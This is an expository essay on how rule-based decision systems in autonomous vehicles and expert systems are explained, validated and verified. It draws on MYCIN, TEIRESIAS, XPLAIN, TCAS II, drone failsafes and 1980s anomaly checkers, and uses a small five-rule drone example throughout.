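# Explanation, Validation and Formal Verification of Rule-Based Decision Systems in Autonomy

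## Rule-based decisions and what assurance has to show

A rule-based decision system is a program that makes decisions using explicit if-then rules. Each rule links a condition to an action or a conclusion, as in "if the battery is low, land". Such programs date from the 1970s, when they mostly gave advice on, for example, medical diagnosis, and they now also make decisions aboard autonomous systems. Rouff and Watkins (2022), in *Assured Autonomy Survey*, count a system as autonomous if it can reach goals set by a human with little or no further input, but they note that practitioners and researchers disagree about where autonomy begins. When nobody is there to stop a bad decision, people need good grounds beforehand for believing that the rules will produce acceptable behaviour. Those grounds can come from reading the rules, from explanations of particular decisions, from tests and from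 proofs, and they differ a good deal in strength.

### Facts, rules and the inference engine

A rule-based system stores facts, which are statements about the present situation, such as "the altitude is 90 metres" or "the radio link is up". Its rule base is the set of if-then rules it uses to make decisions. The inference engine is the program that matches rules to facts and determines which rule fires, meaning which rule's action the system carries out. An expert system combines an inference engine with a rule base taken from human experts.

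Rule-based systems differ from ordinary programs mainly in keeping the rules separate from the engine that applies them. Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a study for NASA, illustrates this with temperature conversion. A conventional program contains one formula for each direction and a test that selects between them. A knowledge-based program can contain the single declaration C = (F − 32) × 5/9, which a general reasoning component solves for whichever quantity is missing. Rushby also distinguishes surface knowledge, the rules of thumb that experts use, from deep knowledge, a model of how something works that supports conclusions beyond those rules. If-then rule bases mostly hold surface knowledge. For example, a rule to land when the battery is low doesn't explain how batteries work, and it reads the same whether its author understood them well or not at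 all.

CLIPS, *A Tool for Building Expert Systems*, is a rule-based programming language that NASA's Johnson Space Center developed between 1985 and 1996. Its engine, which is typical of such systems, compares the rules' conditions with the current facts and puts every matching rule on a list called the agenda. It then executes the top rule, which may add or remove facts and so change which rules are on the agenda. The cycle repeats until the agenda is empty or the engine reaches a set limit. Unlike the author of a conventional program, a CLIPS programmer does not have to specify the sequence of operations, because the rules, the facts and the engine together determine it.

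Rules form chains when one rule's conclusion satisfies another rule's condition. Suppose one rule concludes that a fuel filter is blocked if the pump is running and the fuel pressure is low, and another switches to the reserve line if the filter is blocked. In forward chaining, the engine starts from the readings. If the pump is running and the pressure is low, it adds "filter blocked" to the facts, which satisfies the second rule's condition. In backward chaining, the engine starts from a question, such as whether the filter is blocked, finds a rule that could answer it, and then looks up or requests the state of the pump and the pressure. Backward chaining suits diagnosis, where there is a hypothesis to check and each measurement may take time. A vehicle that has to react to sensor readings as they arrive will usually chain forward.

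### When several rules match

Often more than one rule matches the same facts, and the engine needs a policy for choosing between them, known as conflict resolution. A CLIPS programmer can give each rule a priority, a whole number between −10,000 and 10,000, and the matching rule with the highest number fires first. A rule without a stated priority gets zero, so rules can easily tie. *Conflict Resolution Strategies*, a section of the CLIPS manual, describes seven strategies for breaking ties. The default, called depth, places newly matched rules ahead of older ones, while breadth places them behind. Complexity favours the rule whose condition makes more comparisons, and simplicity favours the rule whose condition makes fewer. If a tie remains, the order is arbitrary and depends on how the current version of the engine works, so the manual advises programmers not to rely on it.

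The policy can matter as much as the rules. Rushby pointed out that the engine's choice may depend on minor variations in the form of the input, or even on irrelevant material in the knowledge base, so nearly identical inputs can lead to very different outputs.

Two drone autopilots with the same list of failsafe conditions and actions may fly differently after the same two faults, because the list doesn't show how each autopilot handles more than one failsafe. In PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, failsafes are rules that trigger an action such as holding position, returning or landing when the battery runs low, the link drops or other traffic comes near. Under the current manual, PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the vehicle takes the most severe of the triggered actions, so landing takes precedence over returning. Under an older edition, PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*,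 if a second failsafe occurred while the vehicle was responding to a first, the autopilot ignored the action the user had set for the second and left the decision to separate system-level and vehicle-specific code. In ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, a battery failsafe that follows a loss of radio signal can change the flight mode set by the signal loss, according to ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*.

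### Where rule bases appear

In autonomous systems, rules often determine what to do when something goes wrong, while other software handles the moment-to-moment steering. The drone failsafes work this way. So does spacecraft fault-protection software, which has to respond to a failing power supply or lost orientation when help from Earth is minutes or hours away. It commonly puts the spacecraft into a safe mode until controllers intervene.

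Large airliners carry a much bigger rule base, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS II. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) outlines its logic. The system extrapolates both aircraft in straight lines to estimate the time to closest approach and the miss distance. If both are small, it models a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of gravity. It picks the direction that gives more separation, and then the gentlest vertical rate that gives enough. Many further rules handle sensor error, pilots who respond differently, several intruders at once, and strengthening, weakening or reversing the advice. TCAS II only advises the pilot, who flies the aircraft. However, Rushby records folklore that users of such aids either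 ignore them or rely on them completely, and that complete reliance makes the aids autonomous systems with a human actuator.

Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano (2026), in *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation*, note that self-adaptive systems often include components that monitor a main controller and trigger a fixed response when it violates a rule. Their research prototype uses a language model to turn goals and legal principles in plain English into candidate logical rules. An automated reasoner then checks those rules before they join the rule base. They tried the prototype on two driving scenarios.

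### The running example

The running example is a rule base far smaller than any of these, for an imaginary unmanned aircraft flying a mission. It has five rules and four yes/no inputs: link lost (L), battery low (B), landing site reported clear (C) and traffic close (T).

| Rule | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | L and not B | Return home |
| R2 | B and C | Land |
| R3 | B and not C | Return home |
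| R4 | T | Evade |
| R5 | L and B | Land |

The engine checks the rules in the order R4, R5, R2, R3, R1 and fires the first one whose condition holds. If none holds, the aircraft continues its mission.

### The vocabulary of assurance

Verification is showing that a system meets its specification, and validation is showing that the specification and the system meet the real need. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, give the usual short form, which is that verification means building the system right and validation means building the right system. Rushby's definitions are more procedural. Verification compares each level of specification, and finally the code, with the level above to check whether it implements that level "fully and exclusively". Validation shows directly that the delivered code satisfies the original user requirements, chiefly by running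 it. The word "exclusively" matters for rule bases because a rule that no requirement calls for fails the comparison even if it does no harm.

Verification and validation both need something to compare the rules with, and for a long time expert systems often had nothing. Green and Keyes, quoted by Rushby, found that requirements were frequently missing, imprecise or changing. They also described a vicious circle in which customers did not ask for verification and validation because no one knew how to do it, and no one learned how because, without that demand, no one tried. Where the rule base is the only statement of what the system should do, it is its own specification, and verification can show only that the program follows its rules.

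Assurance is justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Rouff and Watkins observe that software engineers use the word to mean that an implementation agrees with its requirements, while security specialists use it to mean the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. The international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering*, gives assurance a structure that suits both uses, in which argument and evidence support explicit claims about a system. Certification is an authority's formal acceptance that the evidence is sufficient.

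Formal methods specify systems in mathematical logic and prove or exhaustively check their properties. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report from a specialist workshop, describes a pattern that many such specifications follow, in which the system guarantees some properties on the assumption that others hold. For example, a proof might establish that an aircraft always reaches a landing site, assuming that its battery reading is accurate to within two per cent. If the reading is less accurate than that, the proof no longer guarantees that the aircraft will reach a site.

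Developers seem to rarely use these methods. The survey *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) asked how they had verified and validated autonomous functions. Simulation-based testing was the most common method at 20%, followed by unit and integration testing at 19% and manual review of models or code at 18%. Automated model analysis was the least common at 3%. Only 34 people answered that question, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the gap between the most and least common methods is large.

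### Three questions about a decision

A decision by a rule-based system raises three questions: whether the program followed its rules, whether the rules are right, and whether the facts they were applied to are true. These questions are easy to confuse, but a good answer to one does not settle the others.

Whether the program followed its rules depends on the inference engine. Developers who buy an engine tend to assume that its maker has verified it, though O'Keefe and O'Leary note that specifications of what such engines actually do are rare. That assumption can be wrong. Rushby gives the example of Prolog, a logic programming language whose interpreters omit, for speed, a check that stops a variable from standing for an expression containing that same variable. Without the check, the interpreter can draw conclusions that do not follow from the rules. Still, of the three questions, this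 is the one verification can help most to answer, because the rules and the program are both available to compare.

Whether the rules are right depends on the world outside the program. In 2002 two airliners collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the pilot who should have climbed followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that reversing the advice to the other crew, which was obeying it, would have prevented the collision, but that the logic did not allow the reversal. Their explanation does not involve a malfunction of the program. The rules were based on an assumption about how pilots behave that did not hold for one of the pilots. O'Keefe and O'Leary describe an expert system as both a piece of software and a model of human knowledge, so the model may be wrong even if the software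 is completely verified.

Whether the facts are true depends on sensors, communications and settings. One of PX4's failsafes sends the vehicle home when the estimated remaining flight time falls to the time needed for the return. This rule takes distance into account, which a fixed battery threshold does not. But if the autopilot has no estimate of remaining flight time, for example because nobody has entered the battery's capacity, the failsafe never triggers and PX4 gives no warning that it is inactive. Only the cruder battery threshold then protects the vehicle. Similarly, C in the running example stands for a *report* that the landing site is clear, and the rules have no access to the site itself.

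### Two intuitions about readable rules

Many engineers expect readable rules to be easy to assure. A reviewer can compare a rule with its intended purpose, and an analyst can give a rule written in logic to a proof tool with little translation. Farrell and colleagues write that symbolic approaches, which include rules, are often more transparent and easier to verify than machine learning, though typically less scalable. One of their case studies is DAISY, a prototype for hospital emergency departments whose inference engine applies rules specified by clinicians to suggest diagnoses and investigations. Its designers made the decision process inspectable so that clinicians could check it against their own reasoning. Rehan and colleagues write that rules are still used in safety-critical work because they make behaviour observable at runtime and open to formal verification.

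The opposing view is that readability gives little assurance once rules interact. A person can understand each of several hundred rules and still not know what they do together. Rehan and colleagues hold both views. They write that even a minor change in a large rule base can cause "cascading revisions across numerous interdependent rules". Rushby quotes the computer scientist David Parnas, who blamed the way such programs grow. Developers add a rule whenever they meet a case that the old rules do not handle, and end up with a program "whose behavior is poorly understood and hard to predict".

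TCAS II, an airborne collision avoidance system, is the best-documented example in aviation of rules that have become hard to justify and change. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) reports that its logic, which engineers developed by hand over many years, contained "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost". An attempt to correct one part of the logic had unanticipated effects on other parts. A specialist told the Flight Safety Foundation that "a small set of people really understand the pseudocode." Lincoln Laboratory later designed a successor, ACAS X, which replaces the rules with a table of numbers about 300 megabytes in size. A computer optimizes the table against a statistical model of how aircraft move. An engineer may not be able to follow the resulting logic directly, as the 2010 report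 acknowledges, so confidence has to rest on the method that generates it, together with simulation and flight tests.

The critics of TCAS II were proposing its replacement, so they had reason to emphasize its faults. But they also credit it with significantly reducing the risk of collision, and its developers had tested it throughout on large numbers of simulated encounters. TCAS II is therefore evidence against relying on reading the rules for assurance in a rule base of that size, but hardly evidence against rules in general. O'Keefe and O'Leary thought the claim that expert systems are easy to verify and validate "only marginally true", and that much depended on scale. A small rule-based program may be easier to verify than a large conventional one, but a large expert system has the same problems as any large software project. Reading the rules should work best for a small rule base, such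 as that of the aircraft with five rules.

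## How rule-based systems explain their decisions

A large rule base is hard to judge by reading it through, but any one decision usually depends on only a few of its rules. A program can keep a trace, which records the rules that fired to reach a decision and the facts they fired on. If it prints those rules as an explanation, a reviewer can judge a handful of rules instead of several hundred. The best-known early example is MYCIN, an expert system that Stanford University researchers built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics. They designed it from the start to explain itself so that physicians could accept its advice and learn from it, and they later compared its advice with that of physicians.

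### "Why" and "how" in MYCIN

MYCIN chained backward from a goal, such as identifying an organism, through its rules to questions for the physician. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes the "history tree" in which MYCIN recorded this search. Each node held a goal and the questions or rules that MYCIN had used to pursue it. The tree also recorded whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, why. When a rule's condition raised a new goal, that goal became a node below the one containing the rule.

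MYCIN answers a "why" question by moving up this tree. In one consultation, its fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY instead of answering. MYCIN finds the rule that uses the answer, Rule 37, and prints the rule's goal, which is to determine the organism's category. It then prints the rule in English, separating the conditions already established (the organism's staining, shape and use of oxygen) from the one still open. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives strong evidence, 0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty, that the organism belongs to a family called the Enterobacteriaceae. If the physician types WHY again, MYCIN moves up a level and explains that Rule 3 uses the category to determine the organism's identity.

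A "how" question goes down the tree. The physician can ask how MYCIN arrived at any established condition. For the organism's use of oxygen, the answer is that Rule 27 fired. For the staining, the answer is "You said so", with the number of the question the physician answered. Every chain of "how" questions ends at something the physician typed, for which MYCIN can give no further grounds.

MYCIN generated its explanations from its rules. Its programmers composed every rule from about 60 basic functions and gave each function an English template, so the program could translate any rule into English, including a new one. Swartout (1983) points out in *XPLAIN* that an explanation generated from the code stays consistent with it, whereas programmers who write explanations separately can change the program and forget to change the text.

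### Finding a missing rule with TEIRESIAS

Explanations can also help experts correct a rule base. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, presents TEIRESIAS, a program that let a medical expert who could not program find and repair faults in MYCIN's rules. In the session he published, MYCIN has attributed a patient's blood infection to *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas*. The expert rejects *Pseudomonas* and names two bacteria that should have appeared, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*. TEIRESIAS then works backward from the wrong conclusion:

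1. It displays Rule 184, which concluded *Pseudomonas* partly because the organism's category was unknown. The expert accepts the rule, but replies that MYCIN should have been able to determine the category, namely Enterobacteriaceae.
2. It displays the two rules that could have concluded that category, and marks the condition on which each of them failed. The expert replies that both rules are correct and that neither should have fired.
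3. Since the existing rules are all correct and the conclusion is still wrong, a rule must be missing. TEIRESIAS asks for one that would conclude Enterobacteriaceae for this patient.

The expert types the new rule in English. TEIRESIAS translates it with some mistakes, which the expert corrects. TEIRESIAS then compares the rule with similar ones and reports that most of them also mention where the organism entered the body, so the expert agrees to add that condition. Finally, TEIRESIAS reruns the case with the saved answers, and all three errors disappear. Because the category is now known, Rule 184 no longer fires, and another rule, which had failed before, now identifies the two missing bacteria.

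Davis created this fault by deleting one rule, which he chose to demonstrate many of the program's features. He says that repairing one rule at a time suits the later stages of development, when only a few rules are missing, and he assumes that the inference engine already works. The method also needs an expert who can tell that the diagnosis is wrong. The session therefore shows that an expert can use a trace to find the cause of a known error, but it does not show how often experts would succeed with faults that nobody had planted.

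TEIRESIAS also prompted the expert to record a reason for each new rule, because old rules had sometimes astonished MYCIN's experts by seeming to make little sense. The reason stored with the new rule was that MYCIN had failed to conclude the category, which had let Rule 184 reach a wrong identity. This explains why the expert added the rule but gives no medical grounds for believing it.

### What MYCIN's rules left out

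The medical reasons for MYCIN's rules were missing from its rule base. William Clancey discovered this when he built GUIDON, a program that used the rules to teach medical students. The main example in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug accumulates in developing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN can apply the rule without this information, so nobody had included it. The information is the rule's justification, the reason the rule is a good one, as distinct from the fact that it fired.

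A physician who knows the justification for the rule also knows when to break it. If the infection might kill the child, stained teeth are the lesser harm. In another of Clancey's examples, a form of meningitis normally caught in California's San Joaquin Valley appeared around San Francisco because unusual winds had carried the organism there. A person who understands how the disease spreads can make sense of the new cases, but a program that has only the rules cannot.

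Clancey found that the rules also hid MYCIN's strategy, meaning its plan for deciding what to look into next. For example, one rule links alcoholism to certain bacteria. Before it mentions alcohol, it checks that the patient has meningitis, that the meningitis is bacterial and that the patient is over 17. The age condition stops MYCIN from asking about a child's drinking, and the earlier conditions make it settle the general diagnosis before the specific one. But all of them look like medical evidence, because the rule language could not mark what a condition was for. In other cases, the order of questions followed no strategy. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so it often asked about something first only because someone had entered that rule first.

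The reasons behind the rules were hard to recover later. Physicians often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, and Clancey's team needed many hours with the original authors to reorganize MYCIN's knowledge into a new system, NEOMYCIN, which stated the strategy separately. Years later, Clancey recalled labelling his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He had come to think it would have been more accurate to call them representations of what three particular doctors knew.

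A justification also has no natural stopping point. Clancey notes that the justification for tetracycline soon leads into the theory of chemical bonds. In practice, people are satisfied when an explanation reaches something familiar, which is a weak test of whether it is true. Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis. The explanation is easy to accept and still works as a memory aid, but biological research has discredited it.

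### Recording the reasons in XPLAIN

Swartout addressed this by capturing the reasons while the program was being written. He worked with an existing program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose poisonous dose is not far above its useful one. When a user asked why the old program needed the level of calcium in the blood, it returned the explanation that it was checking sensitivity due to calcium, as a step in beginning therapy. This was accurate but didn't tell a physician what calcium had to do with digitalis.

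XPLAIN generates the advice program from two separate bodies of knowledge. The domain model holds causal facts, such as that digitalis and low potassium each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its normal pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm. The domain principles hold general methods, such as "if some finding makes a drug's dangerous effect worse, check for that finding and reduce the dose if it is present". XPLAIN searches the model for every finding that fits this principle and finds low potassium, high calcium and disease of the heart muscle. It writes a check for each and records every step from the original goal, "administer digitalis", to the finished code. When a user asks "why?", XPLAIN builds its answer from that record, so the answer includes the causal link between potassium and the dangerous rhythm.

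XPLAIN also has to justify how rules combine, which it treats as a separate problem. If a patient has both low potassium and high calcium, it isn't obvious that the program should reduce the dose twice. Before applying one reduction after another, XPLAIN checks in the model that neither condition causes the other, since otherwise it might correct twice for the same problem. It also checks that the two conditions together are worse than either alone.

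This requirement exposed a mistake. The old program had cut the dose by about a third for patients with myxedema, a thyroid disease, on the assumption that it made them more sensitive to digitalis. Myxedema did not meet the condition that its effect should add to the others, so Swartout went back to the medical literature. He found that the disease slows the removal of the drug through the kidneys and does not increase sensitivity, so it belonged in a different part of the calculation. The old program's trace for a patient with myxedema had correctly shown the reduction, but the mistake was found only when someone had to state why the reduction was right.

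That is one fault in one program, and Swartout rebuilt only parts of the old advisor. He did not formally test whether the new explanations helped physicians judge its advice. Somebody must also write the domain model and the principles, and XPLAIN uses both without checking them. If the model contains a false causal link, XPLAIN will generate a faulty check and a persuasive justification for it.

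Swartout and his colleagues later extended the idea in a project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Swartout, Paris and Moore describe the resulting framework, the Explainable Expert System, in *Explanations in knowledge systems*. Besides justifications, it records general problem-solving strategies and the meanings of the system's terms. Its main prototype, the Program Enhancement Advisor, advised programmers on improving their code. Other researchers used recorded justifications to repair knowledge bases. In *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement* (1985), when a program reaches a wrong result, it examines the justifications of its rules to find which underlying belief might be false. TEIRESIAS could lead an expert to a suspect rule, but it did not record the beliefs behind that rule.

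### An accurate trace of a doubtful landing

Even the five-rule aircraft shows the difference between a trace and a justification. Suppose the link is lost, the battery is low, nobody has reported the landing site clear, and there is no traffic close by (L and B are yes, C and T are no). The engine tries R4 first, which fails because there is no traffic. It then tries R5, whose conditions both hold, so R5 fires and the aircraft lands. The trace reads "landing because the link is lost and the battery is low (R5)".

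The trace is accurate and sounds sensible, but the aircraft is about to land on a site that may have people on it. The site doesn't appear in the trace because R5 doesn't test it.

Suppose each rule had to come with a written reason. For R2, it might be that an aircraft with a low battery should land while it still can, provided the ground is clear. For R3, it might be that flying home on a low battery is less dangerous than landing on ground that isn't known to be clear. The reason for R5 would then have to explain why losing the link reverses that judgement, since a lost link neither drains the battery nor clears the site. There may be a good reason, such as that an aircraft nobody can command should not fly far over other people. Or the rule's author may have pictured a clear site and never considered the alternative. Writing the reason down gives a reviewer a specific question to ask,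 even though it doesn't settle which explanation is right.

With a system like XPLAIN, the question would come up sooner. Given the principle "if continuing the flight is dangerous and the ground is clear, land", the system could generate R2. It could not generate R5 from that principle without adding the condition that the site is clear. To keep R5 as it stands, the author would have to supply a second principle, permitting landing on ground that might be occupied, which a reviewer could then accept or reject. R5 also covers two faults at once, and XPLAIN required a separate reason for that kind of combination.

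The trace also omits a condition that comes from the order of the rules. In an ordered list, every rule has the unwritten condition that all the rules before it failed, so the full condition for R5 is that the link is lost, the battery is low *and* there is no traffic close by. Someone who read only the trace would expect the aircraft to land whenever the link is lost and the battery is low, but if traffic were close it would evade instead. A complete explanation would give all three values, which together form a sufficient reason, meaning a minimal set of input values that forces the decision whatever the other inputs are. A reader can work out the unwritten conditions in a list of five rules, but in a list of several hundred, a late rule may have far more unwritten conditions than written ones.

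### Asking "why not?"

People often want to know why a program did one thing rather than another. MYCIN could answer some of these contrastive questions because its history tree included the rules that had failed. When a physician asked why MYCIN had ruled out *Streptococcus*, the program found every rule that could have concluded it and reported what had prevented each from doing so. In Scott and colleagues' example, the only such rule was Rule 33, which required a round organism. If the physician then asked why MYCIN had not concluded that the organism was round, the program answered that the organism was definitely rod-shaped.

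For the aircraft, the useful question is "why didn't you return home?" Two rules could have sent it there. R1 failed because it requires that the battery is *not* low. R3 requires a low battery and a site not reported clear. Both conditions held, and R3 would have fired if the engine had not already stopped at R5. The order of the list therefore overrode a rule that covered this situation. A reviewer learns much more from an answer that includes R3 than from the original trace.

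Users could also ask MYCIN how it had used a particular piece of information. If the aircraft's software allowed this, a reviewer could ask how it had used the report on the landing site. The software would reply that it had not used the report, because the engine stopped before reaching either of the rules that test it. That reply exposes the problem directly, but only to a reviewer who thinks to ask, and only experiments can show how often reviewers do.

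"Why not" answers are also limited to actions that some rule could have produced. If an operator asks why the aircraft didn't circle until someone reported the site clear, the program can report only that it has no rule for circling. It cannot show whether its designers rejected the idea or never thought of it.

### Traces as evidence for validation

A trace is most useful to someone validating a rule base after a decision has raised suspicion. It narrows the search for a fault, as in the TEIRESIAS session. It also helps investigators audit an incident, because they can check whether the rule that fired was in the approved rule base and whether the recorded facts satisfied its condition. If both are true and the software recorded the trace correctly, this is strong evidence that the program followed its rules on that occasion.

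Traces also help experts review rules. Davis argued that experts find it much easier to say what a program was missing in a case it got wrong, with the facts and reasoning laid out, than to say in general what it ought to know about patients. EMYCIN, a general tool for building expert systems that grew out of MYCIN, turned such reviews into repeatable tests. According to *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982), EMYCIN stored the answers that experts had approved and compared them with later results. Where the two differed, it explained why it had reached the wrong conclusions and failed to reach the right ones.

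A trace exists only for a case that somebody has run. The aircraft has four yes/no inputs, so a reviewer could produce and read the traces for all sixteen possible situations. But if nobody tries the situation with a lost link, a low battery and an uncleared site, no trace will show the doubtful landing. For rule bases of realistic size, Suwa and colleagues write that even hundreds of test cases can rarely guarantee that no faults remain.

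Missing rules are even harder to find from traces, because a rule that doesn't exist cannot fire or fail. TEIRESIAS found one only because an expert already knew the right diagnosis. Davis saw no easy way for a program to work out from its own rules that they are incomplete. If no rule draws conclusions about a topic, a rule may be missing, or the topic may be something no rule could conclude, such as the patient's name.

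A trace doesn't show whether the facts it relies on are true. If a faulty sensor reports a low battery when the battery is nearly full, the aircraft will land and produce the same trace as if the reading were correct. An aircraft's chain of explanation ends at a sensor reading or a radio message, just as MYCIN's ended at "You said so", and checking that input requires evidence from outside the rule base.

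### Explanation dialogues with agents

Some autonomous systems have a structure that suits longer conversations. One example is the belief-desire-intention agent, a program that stores beliefs (its current facts), desires (the goals it might pursue) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). Its plans resemble rules, since each specifies the goal it serves, the beliefs that must hold before the agent may use it, and the steps to carry out. The terms come from psychology but refer to ordinary data, so a "belief" that the battery is low is a stored entry.

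Because a plan is linked to a goal, the agent can explain an action by giving its goal as well as the condition that matched. Suppose the aircraft were such an agent and R5 were one of its plans. If the operator asked why it was landing, it could reply that its goal was to end the flight safely, that it believed the link was lost and the battery was low, and that landing was its plan for that situation. The operator could then question any part of the answer. If asked about the battery, the agent would give a sensor reading and the time it was taken. If asked about the goal, it would give a higher goal, much as WHY did in MYCIN.

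The dialogue can stop once the operator disagrees with something, and where it stops indicates the kind of problem. If the operator knows the battery is full, the agent has a wrong fact. If the operator accepts the facts and the goal but would not have landed there, the plan is in question. If the operator thinks the aircraft should have protected people on the ground before itself, the dispute is about the requirements. Sometimes the operator is mistaken, for instance if they had not realized the link was down.

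Such an agent still has only the reasons its designers gave it. It can connect a plan to a goal, but it cannot show that the plan is a good way to achieve that goal. If an operator asked why landing is the right plan when nobody has reported the site clear, the agent could only cite R5, unless R5's author had recorded a reason.

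## Finding conflicts, gaps and redundant rules

A trace covers one decision in one situation, so it can't reveal a fault in a situation nobody has tried. A static checker is a program that searches the rules, without running them, for anomalies, which are structural signs of a likely fault. For example, two rules may give incompatible instructions for the same situation, or a situation may have no rule that applies. Researchers built the best-known checkers for expert systems in the 1980s and early 1990s. The checkers appealed to developers because most anomalies can be recognized without a specification, which the developers often didn't have.

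### Kinds of anomaly

*Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) defines the main anomalies exactly, in logical notation, because earlier tools had used the same words for different things. In this notation, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and p ∧ q → a is a rule that concludes a when p and q both hold. In the table, p and q are conditions or intermediate conclusions, and a and b are final conclusions.

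| Anomaly | Pattern | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | p → a and q → b | p and q can hold together, but a and b are incompatible |
| Redundancy | p → q, q → a and p → a | The first two rules already do the work of the third |
| Subsumption | p → a and p ∧ q → a | The more specific rule adds nothing to the general one |
| Circularity | p → q and q → p | Each conclusion depends on the other |
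| Unreachable conclusion | p → q | q is neither a final conclusion nor a condition of any other rule |
| Rule that cannot fire | p ∧ q → a | p and q can never hold together |
| Missing case | No rule for ¬p | A possible set of inputs leads to no final conclusion |

Under the general definitions, a rule is redundant if deleting it doesn't change the final conclusions for any possible set of inputs. A rule base has a conflict if some possible set of inputs leads to incompatible conclusions, and a missing case, or gap, if some possible set leads to no conclusion.

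These definitions depend on which inputs are possible and which conclusions are incompatible, and a checker can't work that out from the rules. "Land" and "return home" are not logical opposites, so somebody has to declare that an aircraft cannot do both. Somebody also has to declare that no patient is both male and pregnant, or the checker will report missing rules for pregnant men. When a record breaks such a constraint, the checker still may not be able to tell which entry is wrong. *Use of Metaknowledge in the Verification of Knowledge-Based Systems* (Morell, 1989) gives the example of a database of football players in which Joe is male and pregnant. The sex is wrong if Joe is short for Josephine, but the pregnancy is wrong if Joe is the quarterback Joe Montana.

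An anomaly need not be a fault, and the type of anomaly reported may not reveal its cause. Suppose a checker reports that p ∧ q → a is redundant because the rule base also contains p → a. The longer rule may be unnecessary, or the shorter one may be missing a condition, in which case deleting the longer rule would make things worse. Some redundancy is deliberate, for example to shorten a long chain of reasoning, but even deliberate redundancy is risky. *Approximate declarative semantics for rule base anomalies* (Zhang and Luqi, 1999) points out that a maintainer may later change one of two redundant rules and overlook the other. In a system like MYCIN, which adds up weights of evidence, redundant rules can also count the same evidence twice.

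### ONCOCIN's tables

Suwa and colleagues wrote what is generally believed to be the first such checker, in 1982. It examined the rules of ONCOCIN, a Stanford system that advised physicians on treating cancer patients in trials of chemotherapy. The checker first divided the rules into groups, each of which set the same quantity (such as a dose) in the same context (such as a particular drug within a particular treatment). It then processed each group separately:

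1. It collected every quantity that the group's conditions mentioned.
2. It made a table of all combinations of those quantities' values, with the rules that applied to each combination and the conclusions they drew.
3. It searched the table for combinations with conflicting conclusions, repeated conclusions or no conclusion.

In the published example, the rules set a reduced dose of the drug Cytoxan. They depended on three things: whether the patient's blood counts called for a reduction, the number of the chemotherapy cycle, and the number of cycles since significant radiation. The last two could be any whole number, but the rules tested only whether they were 1, so the checker needed just two values for each, "1" and "other", and eight combinations covered every case. It found one conflict, one redundancy and two gaps. For each gap, it could print a proposed rule in English, leaving the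 dose blank for the expert to fill in.

Two rules gave different doses for the same combination, but this did not count as a conflict because one of them was a default, which ONCOCIN tried only after all the ordinary rules had failed. The checker took this part of the firing order into account.

The developers ran the checker while building ONCOCIN, and it revealed missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. The conflicts and redundancies usually arose because a rule had the wrong context and had ended up in the wrong table. Once, the checker proposed a rule for a combination that made no medical sense. When the team discussed why, they realized that several yes/no quantities would be better represented as values of one quantity. The specialists and programmers all found the tables much easier to interpret than a list of rules. Suwa and colleagues don't say how many of the checker's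 reports were useful.

### Following chains of rules

CHECK, which Lockheed developed in 1985, compared every pair of rules in a rule base. A rule base with n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the aircraft's five rules would need 10 comparisons. For each pair, CHECK recorded how the rules' conditions were related, how their conclusions were related, and whether one rule's conclusion appeared among the other's conditions. It used the last of these to detect circularity, by tracing links from rule to rule until one led back to its starting point. According to the 1992 survey by Preece and colleagues, CHECK reported a conflict only if two rules had logically identical conditions.

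That misses conflicts that arise through a chain. Suppose the two rules about the blocked fuel filter share a rule base with a third:

- pump running ∧ fuel pressure low → filter blocked
- filter blocked → use the reserve line
- fuel pressure low → stay on the main line

If the pump is running and fuel pressure is low, the rules select both fuel lines. But the conditions of the two conflicting rules, "filter blocked" and "fuel pressure low", share no terms.

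KB-Reducer, from AT&T Bell Laboratories, solved this by translating every conclusion back into inputs. It started with the rules whose conditions were all inputs and worked upwards, labelling each conclusion with the smallest sets of inputs that led to it. In the example, the label for "filter blocked" is {pump running, pressure low}, and "use the reserve line" inherits it. The label for "stay on the main line" is {pressure low}. Since the larger set contains the smaller one, any situation that selects the reserve line also selects the main line, and KB-Reducer would report a contradiction. If neither set contained the other, the program combined them and reported a potential contradiction, unless an expert had declared that combination impossible. KB-Reducer could not build labels for rules that formed a loop, so developers had to remove any loops first. It also did not look for gaps.

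Lockheed's next tool, EVA, used automated proof. It tested whether a rule was redundant by removing it, assuming that its conditions held, and trying to prove its conclusion from the remaining rules. It looked for conflicts by trying to prove every conclusion in a set that someone had declared incompatible, assuming whatever inputs it needed. If it succeeded, those assumptions described a situation in which the conflict would occur. The published examples were small, and Preece reports in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that Lockheed stopped developing EVA and that nobody inside or outside the company was using it.

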